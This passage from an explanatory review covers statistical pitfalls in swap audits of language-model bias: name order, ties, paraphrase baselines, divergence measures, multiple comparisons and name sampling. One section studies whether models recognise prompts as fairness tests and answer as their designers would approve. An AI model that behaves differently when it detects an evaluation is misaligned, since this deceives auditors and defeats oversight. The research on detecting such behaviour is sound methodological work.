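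Name order can create a false racial gap in an audit. If White names came first in 60% of prompts and Black names in 20%, the White names would gain about 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.044 positions from the order alone, which is the size of the Hispanic disadvantage in Lukk's rankings. Both studies prevented this by balancing the order.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found a mistake in part of their own data. They had reworded the hiring instructions and tested the new versions on a smaller set of applications. With one rewording, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White names, which would have meant that a trivial edit produced a large racial penalty.

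The cause was the way the researchers had assigned names to applications. If a deck of cards repeats the order spade, heart, diamond, club and is dealt to four players in turn, each player gets only one suit. The researchers' schedule had a similar flaw, so some applications appeared mostly with Black names and others mostly with White ones. With the original instructions, applications given Black names had averaged 2.96 and those given White names 3.39.

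When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording on the racial gap was −0.01. A new sample with the same quota of names from each group for every application also showed almost no effect. The full design was balanced, and the researchers introduced the error only by taking a subset of it. Auditors can introduce the same error when they analyze only part of a dataset, such as the prompts that a model did not refuse.

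### What a tie means

The models Lukk tested almost always gave equal sums to claimants who differed only in race or gender. One explanation is that the models recognized the prompt as a bias test and gave the answer its designers would approve of. Lukk considers two other explanations. The prompts may resemble bias tests in the training data, so that a model reacts to them without recognizing their purpose. Alternatively, the models may split the money equally because that is the correct answer.

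Lukk regards the behavior as specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when the appeals differed in the cause of the hardship. But unlike a name, the cause is relevant to who deserves help. Vohra and Ravikiran provide a better comparison with groups whose applicants differed only in an irrelevant detail (a hobby or neighborhood). The models tied every applicant in these groups, as they did in the transparent groups, but never in the disguised or placebo groups.

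The instructions allowed equal ranks for applications that deserved equal priority, as identical applications do. A model with no racial preference would rank them equally, but so would a model whose preference appears only when the applications differ. A tie therefore doesn't show whether the model has a racial preference.

Forcing the model to choose doesn't solve the problem. Vohra and Ravikiran decided against it because ranking identical applications would produce an arbitrary order, apart from the effect of position. Even if the model favored some names, it might do so only to break ties, as GPT-4o may have done when choosing between countries.

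### Measuring test recognition

To find out whether the models recognized the audit, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session, showed each model a request it had received, and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model picked from five options, one of which was a test of fairness or demographic bias. In the other, it answered in its own words, and a program searched the answer for certain keywords.

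| Type of request | Called a fairness test: five options | Called a fairness test: own words |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 100% | 89% |
| Irrelevant detail | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo | 74% | 5% |

The disguise seems to fail in the middle column and succeed in the last, apparently because listing "fairness" among the options suggested that answer. The placebo groups contained no racial contrast, yet the models called them fairness tests slightly more often than they did the disguised groups. Subtracting the placebo rate from the disguised rate gives −4 percentage points with options and −3 without, so neither version shows that models noticed the racial contrast.

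When given the five options, Qwen3.5 classified 33% of disguised groups as fairness tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 classified all of them that way. Gemini 3.1 Pro also classified 96% of single applications as fairness tests, even though these had no other applicant for comparison.

Vohra and Ravikiran treat the free answers as a lower bound on recognition and the multiple-choice answers as an upper bound. Both measure how a model answers questions about a request afterward. The model might have recognized the test while ranking the applicants and not mentioned it later, or it might not have considered the request's purpose until asked.

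It is also unclear how much recognition affects the answers, because models recognized nearly all the transparent groups and tied all of them, leaving no variation to compare. A better experiment would keep the applications different and vary only how much the prompt looks like a test, for example by adding a sentence about a fairness review. Disguised prompts also lack the context of a real product, which can change a model's choices.

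### Ten bias tests on ten models

Auditors sometimes use bias tests, each with its own questions and scoring, to decide which model is least biased. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten such tests and ran them on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. All ten tested for gender stereotypes about occupations, but in different ways. For instance, one had models describe imaginary workers, and another had them choose between equally qualified job candidates.

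Eight of the ten tests detected bias. In the other two, most models almost always gave a neutral answer such as "unknown" or "equal". The count of eight is lenient, because the researchers averaged the size of each model's bias and ignored its direction, and random error alone can push that average above zero. In one of the eight tests, the average was 0.04 when direction was ignored and 0.00 when it was included.

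To measure whether the tests ranked the models alike, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's W:

W = 12S ÷ [m²(n³ − n)],

where m is the number of tests and n the number of models. To get S, add up each model's ranks across the tests, subtract the average total from each total, and sum the squares. W is 1 if all tests give the same ranking and 0 if every model has the same total. For the eight tests and the nine models that answered all of them, W was 0.07. Random rankings would average about 0.12, so there was no sign of agreement. With so few models, however, the study could have missed weak agreement, since W had to exceed 0.23 to be significant.

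The tests may rank the models differently because they measure different things or because each one is imprecise. To separate these explanations, Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, which should be easier to tell apart. Some tests became more reliable, meaning that the two halves of a test's questions ranked the models more similarly. The reliability of the test with imaginary workers rose from 0.39 to 0.71. But the tests still ranked the models differently, even among the six weaker models alone (W = 0.11). The researchers conclude that the tests probably measure different things.

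That is plausible, but imprecision could still explain much of the disagreement. The expected correlation between two tests is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

BiasLab, the researchers' own test, had a reliability of only 0.22 when the weaker models were included. Even if BiasLab and the test with imaginary workers measured exactly the same thing, their expected correlation would be √(0.71 × 0.22), or about 0.40. This comparison also lacks the two most reliable tests, because the researchers did not run them on the weaker models.

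The direction of bias often depended on the question format. Models that had to choose between equal candidates tended to choose women, but their descriptions of imaginary workers followed male stereotypes. When the candidates differed in social class, the models chose the working-class one in 273 of 278 decisions. But in the same kind of choice, they favored younger candidates over older ones, which matches the stereotype, and a test with yes-or-no decisions found no overall preference for either gender.

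Refusals can also affect a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every choice between male and female candidates, so it had no score on that test. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, since counting them as "least biased" would reward a model for not answering.

### Ratings with a top and a bottom

A limited rating scale can make a constant effect look as if it varies. Suppose changing a name from A to B always adds 0.4 to a model's underlying evaluation, but the highest rating the model can give is 5. If the evaluation with name A is 4.8, the rating can rise by only 0.2.

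| Application | Underlying evaluation: A | Underlying evaluation: B | Rating: A | Rating: B | Gap in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

An auditor who saw only the ratings would report that the name matters less for strong applicants, an interaction between name and applicant strength. Rounding can also create an apparent interaction. If the model must answer in whole numbers, evaluations of 3.0 and 3.4 both become 3, while 3.3 and 3.7 become 3 and 4, so the same difference of 0.4 disappears in one case and becomes a full point in the other.

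The same change in log-odds also moves a probability less when it is near 0% or 100%. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of "yes" raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but raises 95% only to 97%. This matters when comparing formats, which is itself a test for an interaction: whether the effect of a name differs between, say, a rating and a decision. If most applicants get a 5 in the rating format and about half get a "yes" in the decision format, the name can appear to matter only in the decision.

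*CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots reinforce one-sided emotional attachment, shows how much the choice of judge can change the measured effects. It used two models as judges and compared each chatbot's scores in a treatment and a control condition. One judge rarely gave a zero, so its average for the control conversations was 1.207, compared with 0.289 for the other judge. Its higher control scores left less room for an increase in the treatment condition. Of 24 effects, 1 was negative under one judge and 8 were negative under the other, though both judges ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order.

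Auditors can check whether a scale's limit explains a result by looking at scores far from that limit. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this for models that grade other models' work. Grades fell more near the top of the five-point scale, which suggested a ceiling effect. But grades away from the top still fell by an average of 0.227 points, so the ceiling could not explain the whole drop.

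Auditors can also repeat the audit with a different scale to check whether the difference between names depends on the scale. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing only the format, range or sign of a scale shifted normalized scores by about 0.10 on average and moved roughly 20% of texts into a different category. If the shift is the same size for both names in a swap audit, it doesn't affect the difference between them.

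A statistical model can also treat ratings as ordered categories without assuming that the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 1 to 2. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends one in which

P(score = k) ∝ exp[Σₘ₌₁ᵏ (θ − δ − α − τₘ)].

Here θ is the ability of the system receiving the score, δ is the difficulty of the item, α is the severity of the rater, and τₘ is the threshold for moving up to category m. An auditor could add a term for the name, and the name's effect could then stay constant near the top of the scale even though the gap in average ratings shrinks there. According to the paper, treating ordered scores as evenly spaced numbers can reverse an estimated effect, and collecting more data doesn't correct this. But if nearly every rating is a 5, any formula has little information to use.

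Interactions need particular care because auditors often search for many at once. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) looked for combinations of identities, such as "lesbian" and "Christian", that changed simulated people's answers to personality and mental health questionnaires by more than the two identities did separately. In a fresh sample of 5,000 simulated people, only 52% of the combinations it had flagged were significant again. Larger models tended to have more flagged combinations when the analysis used individual questions (a correlation of 0.68), but model size had little relationship to the number flagged when the analysis used total scores (0.16).

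### Training a model to ignore the swap

Developers can train a model to respond similarly to both versions of a swapped prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or White) or gender (female or male). They labeled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, and trained a small Qwen model on pairs where it should not.

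Ordinary training made the problem worse. Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model in this study gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a White or male person. Training on each version of the prompt separately therefore taught the Qwen model to answer the two versions differently.

The most successful remedy compared answers under the same prompt. Let x be a prompt about a woman and x′ the same prompt about a man, with answers y and y′. Let r be the reward, and let τ rewrite an answer for the other person, for example by changing "he" to "she". The training then reduces

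½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

The first half compares answers written for the woman with answers written for the man and then reworded for her. It scores both under the woman's prompt, so a general tendency to score that prompt higher or lower cancels out. The second half makes the same comparison under the man's prompt.

This method scored best when other models graded open-ended answers for differences in advice, assumed ability and tone, and for irrelevant remarks about race or gender. But none of the methods made the model as even-handed as it had been before reward training, when it was also much less helpful.

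A simpler method, which pushed the model to predict the same next word for both prompts, did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests. In open-ended answers, however, the model inserted short phrases about the person's race or gender, and the two answers then diverged. A good score on a test with fixed options therefore doesn't show that a model treats people alike when it writes them a letter or gives them advice.

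Training of this kind also makes swap audits harder to interpret. The training pairs change the words that name a group, and the fixed-option tests signal the group with labels or names. A model could learn to ignore those words and still react to a dialect, a neighborhood or a school. OLMo2's reaction to dialect in Tonneau and colleagues' study makes this plausible. The training might instead carry over to other cues, which an auditor can check by testing a cue the developer did not use. If the gap between Emily and Lakisha disappears but the gap between dialects stays at 5 percentage points, the training has changed the model's response to names but not to dialect.

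## Sensitivity to any change of wording

A model may change its answer after an entity swap simply because the wording changed, regardless of what the new word means. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy, Goldberg and Wallace measured this effect by giving a small model from the DeepSeek-R1 family 919 diagnosis questions from a medical exam, leaving out any where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the model's answers, while rewording one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1%.

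A gap of 0.8 percentage points could easily arise by chance, so the experiment gives no good reason to think this model reacts to gender more than to any other edit. An auditor who ran only the swap might still report that gender affects about one diagnosis in seven. Every swap changes the wording along with the group, so Yang and colleagues argue that its effect means little until the auditor compares it with a paraphrase baseline.

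Their opening example is less clear-cut for a larger DeepSeek-R1 model, which changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. This 1.4-point difference was statistically significant, so gender did seem to affect the model's answers, but by much less than the raw 7.4% suggests.

### Building the baseline

Larger edits to a prompt change more answers, so a fair baseline has to change the wording as much as the swap does. Yang and colleagues reworded 100 medical cases to different degrees and asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each patient could manage at home. Changing 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the answers, and changing 60% of the tokens altered 14%.

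Their method has four steps:

1. Count the tokens that the swap inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the number of tokens in the original prompt.
2. Have another model reword the original without changing its meaning, altering the same share of tokens. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. If it failed, they used the closest version that didn't exceed the target.
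3. Give the model under test all three versions, and measure how far the swap and the paraphrase each move its answer from the original.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first for each prompt, then test whether the average difference is above zero.

In one case, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Her message is 58 tokens long, and the gender swap changes one of them. The matching paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

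If d is the distance between two answers, the difference for prompt i is

Δᵢ = d(original, swapped) − d(original, paraphrased).

A positive average means that the swap moves the model's answers more than a rewording of the same size does.

### Measuring shifts that don't flip the answer

The simplest choice for d is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't, which gives a comparison of flip rates. This ignores any shift that leaves the most likely answer unchanged. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, "no" becomes three times as likely, but d is still 0.

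Yang and colleagues prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares all the probabilities. To calculate it, average the two sets of probabilities, measure how far each set is from that average, and take the mean of the two results. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after the edit, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

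KL(P ‖ M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂[P(k) ÷ M(k)].

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Probability of "yes" before | After | Does the answer flip? | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.007 |

Both probabilities fall by 10 points, but only the second fall affects the flip rate, even though its divergence is smaller. Like the flip rate, the divergence has no sign. A rise from 0.85 to 0.95 would also give a divergence of 0.021, so the measure can't show whether an edit helped or hurt the person in the prompt.

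### A medical audit with a paraphrase baseline

In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues reported that models were more sensitive than people to a patient's gender and style of writing. They rewrote medical cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, make the patient sound uncertain, or add "colorful" language such as "wow" and "really". Four models and a group of medical students then decided whether each patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a resource such as a test or referral.

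The comparison with people could not separate a reaction to gender from a reaction to any edit. Gourabathina and colleagues also measured stability with mutual information, which is high when the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to the other well. This is a problem because mutual information is always low for someone who gives nearly the same answer to every case, even if the edits never change their answers.

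A reader who says "yes" to 99 of 100 cases and gives exactly the same answers after the edit has a mutual information of only 0.08 bits. A reader who says "yes" to half the cases and changes 10% of the answers, equally in both directions, scores 0.53 bits and so looks much more stable despite changing more answers. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or other resource, which may account for part of their apparent instability.

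Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 cases with two Llama 3.1 models, using the paraphrase baseline and five measures of change. With four kinds of edit and three questions, this made 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, and all five were for colorful language in the smaller model. The largest excess was in its answers about managing at home, which colorful language changed 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. None of the tests for swapping or removing gender was significant.

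The gender edits also had no larger effect than a simpler baseline edit, which added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the otherwise unchanged case. Uncertain and colorful language often had a larger effect than the baseline, but those edits change far more text.

Many auditors use a weaker check and run the same prompt several times to see how much the answers vary by chance. Yang and colleagues also did this, with ten answers per prompt. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed a larger difference than chance variation would produce. Twelve of those 14, including two gender swaps in the larger Llama model, were not significant against the paraphrase baseline on any measure. Repeated runs can therefore show that two texts get different answers, but not that a swap has more effect than harmless rewording. However, the drop from 14 significant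 results to two may be partly due to the tests themselves, because they use different statistics and the one with paraphrases is more demanding.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, still has no paraphrase baseline. The researchers tested five models on 6,232 versions of medical cases and had ten physicians judge 2,454 of them. They scored both models and physicians against the physicians' majority recommendation for the original version. The models generally lost more accuracy than the physicians when the text changed.

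They also checked whether the edits had changed the medical facts, by keeping only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. On average, Qwen2.5-32B still lost 13.0 percentage points of accuracy and GPT-4o lost 3.6. This makes it less likely that altered facts explain the models' errors. But this selection guarantees that the physicians look stable, and it doesn't show how the models would have reacted to a harmless paraphrase.

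Their results for gender suggest that a paraphrase might have had a similar effect. On the question of whether the patient should be seen in person, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 92.7% on the original cases to 79.1% when the researchers swapped the patient's gender and 76.8% when they removed it. If the model applied different standards to women and men, we would expect swapping the gender to have a larger effect than removing it. The similar falls are easier to explain as a general sensitivity to rewriting.

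### Can the method detect a real effect?

Yang and colleagues tested their method with a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one. The matching paraphrases changed the answer in about 3% of cases for the smaller model and in none for the larger one.

The negative control was the same question with the patient's age raised by one year. Only one of the ten tests (five measures for each of two models) gave a marginally significant result (p = 0.046), which is unsurprising with that many tests.

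The positive control is an easy test, because a method that detects a change in 87% of answers could still miss a change in 2%. For better evidence about smaller effects, the researchers ran a simulation in which they added artificial shifts to the models' log-odds and counted how often each measure detected them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence reliably detected moderate shifts that the flip rate almost always missed. When there was no shift, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

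However, each artificial shift was equally likely to raise or lower the probability of "yes". The simulation therefore shows that the method can detect erratic reactions to an edit, but it does not show how well the method would detect a small, consistent preference for one group.

### Paraphrases that change the meaning

The method also assumes that the paraphrases change nothing that could affect the recommendation, which is doubtful when they are long. The colorful version of the message about sneezing required 222 token changes to a text of 58 tokens. After 50 attempts, GPT-5.2 had produced a paraphrase with 142 changes. This paraphrase adds that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and includes a new question about whether to "consider this urgent". Both additions could affect a medical recommendation.

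Such additions inflate the baseline, so a real effect of the swap has to be bigger to stand out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test conservative. This may help explain why uncertain language did not exceed the baseline.

The gender results are less exposed to this problem because the edits were small. In 196 of 200 cases, the paraphrase for a gender edit came within half a percentage point of the target. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came that close, and the rest changed too little. Changing too little makes the baseline too easy to exceed, which could exaggerate the result for colorful language. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, because half of the colorful paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target.

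Two edits that change the same number of tokens may not be equally important. Changing "man" to "woman" alters who the patient is, while changing "somewhat" to "fairly" only adjusts the strength of a symptom. Yang and colleagues accept that other baselines are possible, and mainly argue that auditors should use some baseline of this kind.

The small samples limit what the null results can show. On the exam questions, the gender swap changed the larger model's answers 1.4 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. An effect of that size would change only one or two extra answers among the 100 medical cases, so the lack of a significant gender effect there doesn't rule it out. The study doesn't report an equivalence test, which could show whether any remaining effect is too small to matter. Yang and colleagues say that a null result means only that the effect was indistinguishable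 from the baseline.

A null result also doesn't make a model safe to use. A model that changes 14% of its diagnoses when someone rewords a sentence is unreliable for patients of any gender. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of simulated susceptibility to misinformation, points out that a low flip rate doesn't guarantee fairness, because a model may still respond to details that correlate with the group.

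### Claims about size and claims about direction

The most disputable reanalysis uses the 70 decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues used to test Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues gave them to the two Llama models and compared 14 descriptions of a person with a reference description, a 60-year-old white man. Some effects were large; for example, describing the person as Black raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. But none of the 14 comparisons was significant against the paraphrase baseline in either model.

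All the tests in this reanalysis measured whether a change of race, gender or age moved the answers further than a paraphrase did, regardless of direction. But Tamkin and colleagues had claimed that Claude 2.0 tended to favor some groups over others, which is a claim about direction, and their discrimination score is a signed average.

To see why this matters, let Dᵢ be the change in log-odds when an auditor swaps the group in prompt i, and Pᵢ the change after a paraphrase. Suppose

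Dᵢ = τ + uᵢ and Pᵢ = vᵢ,

where τ is a consistent preference for one group, and uᵢ and vᵢ are erratic reactions to wording that average zero over many prompts. The erratic reactions make every unsigned measure larger, but they tend to cancel in a signed average.

In an invented audit of 400 prompts, let τ be 0.3 and let uᵢ and vᵢ vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Typical results would be:

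| | Swap | Paraphrase | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change, ignoring direction | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.12) |
| Average signed change | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) |

The signed comparison shows a clear preference even though the comparison of sizes shows no effect. Both results are correct, because the swap pushes the answers toward one group while barely adding to the amount they change.

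An auditor can claim that a model is especially sensitive to gender only after showing that a gender swap moves answers further than a paraphrase does. Claiming that the model favors men requires a signed average over many prompts and a check that harmless rewording doesn't produce a similar average. Yang and colleagues recorded the log-odds for the reference, the changed description and the paraphrase, so they could have made this signed comparison for the decision scenarios. They report only unsigned tests because each description was compared with a single reference, which fit their method for estimating direction less neatly. Their results therefore don't establish whether the Llama models favor the groups they appeared to favor.

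### A directional effect that survives

Yang and colleagues did test direction with Bias-in-Bios, a collection of real professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models to identify each person's profession from 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of women and men in each profession. They then swapped the gender in every biography and measured the change in the log-odds of "professor" relative to a paraphrase.

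With equal numbers of men and women, their estimate amounts to

β = ½ [average change from man to woman − average change from woman to man].

If editing a biography always lowers the log-odds of "professor" by the same amount, that amount appears in both averages and cancels out, leaving only the effect that changes sign when the swap is reversed.

Making the subject a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by an estimated 0.52 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter one, both far beyond what chance could explain. A drop of 0.5 would reduce a 50% probability to 38%.

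The swap rarely changed the answer. The larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher with the swap than with paraphrases, and its Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.005 higher. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20 across biographies, so they were usually too far from zero for a shift of half a unit to change the predicted profession. The same bias could change more answers in a task where the log-odds are often close to zero.

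In Young and Matthews's audit of emergency triage, by contrast, many answers changed but the changes favored neither gender by much. Nemotron-3-Super, an NVIDIA model, changed its urgency rating in 43.8% of pairs after a gender swap, the highest rate of the five models. The change went against the woman in about 21.0% of pairs and against the man in 22.8%, a net difference of 1.8 points against men.

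A ratio of changes in the two directions can also mislead. When Young and Matthews told DeepSeek-V3.1 to reason step by step, its flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. The ratio of changes against women to changes against men fell from 2.15 to 1.35, but the net difference against women grew from 4.4 to about 8.6 percentage points because there were so many more changes overall.

### When wording effects don't cancel

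A signed average removes wording effects only if they differ from prompt to prompt. Yang and colleagues repeated an audit of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, on 50 cases about pain treatment and found wording effects that didn't average out. Five of 28 comparisons between racial and gender groups were significant. But the paraphrases also shifted the average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 comparisons, and 18 of those shifts were significant after correction. One possible reason is that a single model writes paraphrases in a consistent style, which could push the answers in the same direction each time.

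The estimate depends on the baseline. Describing a patient as Asian instead of White changed the log-odds of treatment by −0.004 relative to the paraphrases and by −0.087 relative to an added sentence ("This patient record has been reviewed."). For Black patients, the two estimates were +0.117 and +0.034. Switching from the paraphrases to the added sentence lowered both estimates by 0.083. The biographies did not have this problem because the researchers swapped gender in both directions.

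Auditors can also rewrite the whole prompt in several ways and repeat the swap in each version. Tamkin and colleagues did this with Claude 2.0, rewriting their scenarios as first-person accounts, bulleted lists, lists of pros and cons, emotional appeals and sloppy notes. The effects were larger with emotional language and smaller in formal lists, but their direction stayed broadly the same. This supports their original claim more strongly than the reanalysis weakens it, because it tests the direction of the effects in the same model.

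*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for moral dilemmas that reveal the race or gender of someone involved. The size of the net effect varied across four wordings of the question, but decisions consistently shifted against the person much more often than in the person's favor. This check covered only 20 dilemmas and some of the models.

Wording can also change the size of a measured difference inside a model. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) examined how far apart models' internal representations of different groups are. When the researchers replaced template sentences with more natural paraphrases, a standardized measure of the distance between genders in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.3 to 2.8. The genders were still almost perfectly distinguishable, so an auditor using only templates would have correctly found that the model represents them differently but overestimated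 the difference about threefold.

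## Multiple comparisons, sampling error and unequal variance

A model's erratic reactions to individual prompts don't cancel out completely in a finite set, so a model that treats two countries alike will still show a small gap between them. At the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 such gaps will be statistically significant by chance. That risk is tolerable for a single planned comparison, but a swap audit can easily produce thousands of comparisons.

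### How false findings multiply

An auditor who compares every country with every other makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, where n is the number of countries.

| Countries | Pairs | Expected false findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 |
| 197 | 19,306 | 965 |

The last column assumes that the model treats all the countries alike. Pairs that share a country aren't independent, because if Norway's score happens to come out high, it will exceed several others at once. This makes false findings come in clusters but doesn't change their average number. With 20 countries, the chance of at least one false finding is about 92%.

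The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 190 pairs, a gap counts only if its p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if no real difference exists) is below 0.00026. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, but it misses many real gaps. Holm's version gives the same protection and misses fewer. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

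The Benjamini–Hochberg correction has a different aim, which is to limit the expected share of false findings among those the auditor reports. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/m,

and accepts the k smallest. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
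|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

In this invented example, four results are significant without correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through thousands of pairs for gaps to investigate further. An auditor who plans to claim that a model disadvantages a particular country needs a stricter correction, such as Holm or Bonferroni.

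The result also depends on which tests the auditor corrects together. In their pain-management audit of November 2026, Young and Matthews gave 17 models, some at more than one reasoning setting, descriptions of patients in pain. They compared seven combinations of race and sex with a White man, which produced 1,386 comparisons. Twenty-five had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the whole study. When they applied Holm's correction separately to each set of seven comparisons, six remained significant. All six showed a higher pain rating or more frequent opioid offers for a Black patient.

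The six results that survived correction came from five of the 198 sets, about as many sets as chance alone could produce. In 96 of the sets, the models had judged only six medical cases, too few for any result to survive. Each of the other 102 had up to a 5% chance of at least one false finding, so chance could produce findings in up to about five of them.

When the prompt stated the patient's race, Black patients got higher average pain ratings than White patients in 15 of 17 model configurations, which is some evidence against chance. But the median difference was only 0.03 points on a ten-point scale, and results from models trained on similar data are not independent. A slight tendency to rate Black patients' pain higher is plausible, but the six results that survived correction don't establish it on their own.

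### Choices made after seeing the data

An auditor can have a multiple-comparisons problem even after running only one test. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths". If different data would have led the auditor to run a different test, the p-value understates how easily chance could have produced a reportable result.

Swap audits involve many such choices. An auditor can drop refusals or count them, analyze ratings or decisions, and pool the models or test them separately. Suppose the auditor finds no racial gap overall, notices one among women in the loan templates, and tests only that. Each step may seem reasonable, but a Bonferroni correction can't account for tests the auditor would have run if the data had looked different.

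The usual protection is to fix the analysis in advance, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with their 36 planned comparisons. Another is to explore half of the prompts, then use the other half to test any patterns found.

Young and Matthews call their analysis exploratory because they did not preregister the study and wrote the hypotheses in their final form after seeing the first results. They also report that one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim runs, although its data had not changed. Their test estimated each p-value from 10,000 random patterns, and adding other models to the analysis changed which patterns it drew. A result could therefore have become significant because of when someone ran the script. To fix this, they raised the number of patterns to 200,000 and gave each comparison its own random sequence.

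### The top and bottom of a ranking

Suppose 20 countries have the same true score, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.10. Sampling error alone will put the highest and lowest estimates about 0.37 apart on average. With 197 countries, the gap will be about 0.55. An auditor who picks the two extremes and tests them as if they were any other pair will usually find a significant difference.

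Real differences don't remove the problem, because a country usually reaches the top through a combination of a high true score and a lucky error. If the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed, the best estimate of a country's true distance from the average is

observed distance × true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance).

When the variance from sampling error equals the true variance between countries, a country that scores 0.4 above average is probably only about 0.2 above it. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. An auditor can also choose the extreme countries with one set of prompts and measure them with another. In *LLM GerryMandering*, only 52% of the flagged identity combinations were significant again in a fresh sample.

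### Why more queries don't replace more names

Answers from a language model cost little, so an audit can collect many of them and shrink its standard errors. But if it reuses the same few names, the estimate becomes more precise only for those names.

Suppose an auditor tests five names per group with 1,000 prompts for each name. Names within a group differ in their true average rating, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and single answers vary around a name's average with a standard deviation of 1. For k names per group and n prompts per name, the standard error of the gap between the groups is

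SE = √[2 × (0.3²/k + 1²/(kn))].

With k = 5 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √[2 × (0.018 + 0.0002)], or about 0.19. Almost all of it comes from variation among the names. If the auditor treats all 5,000 answers per group as independent, the standard error appears to be √(2/5,000), or 0.02.

| Names per group | Prompts per name | Total prompts | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.191 |
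| 5 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.190 |
| 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.063 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 10,000 over more names cuts it by two-thirds. If the two groups of names have the same average in the population, an auditor who uses the mistaken standard error of 0.02 will still find a "significant" gap in more than 80% of such audits.

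The smaller figure, 0.02, is the right measure of uncertainty for an auditor who wants to know only how a model treats these ten names, because the names can then be treated as fixed. An auditor making a claim about Black and White names in general has to treat the ten as a sample and include the variation between names in the calculation.

Psychologists have discussed this problem for decades. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticized language researchers who tested a few words and drew conclusions about words in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, make the same argument about experiments that show people photographs of particular Black and White faces. Researchers seldom take the sampling of the photographs into account, despite many warnings. The remedy is a statistical model with random effects, which are terms for the variation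 between sampled items. For a swap audit, it could be

rating = β₀ + β₁ × group + name effect + scenario effect + (scenario × group) effect + error.

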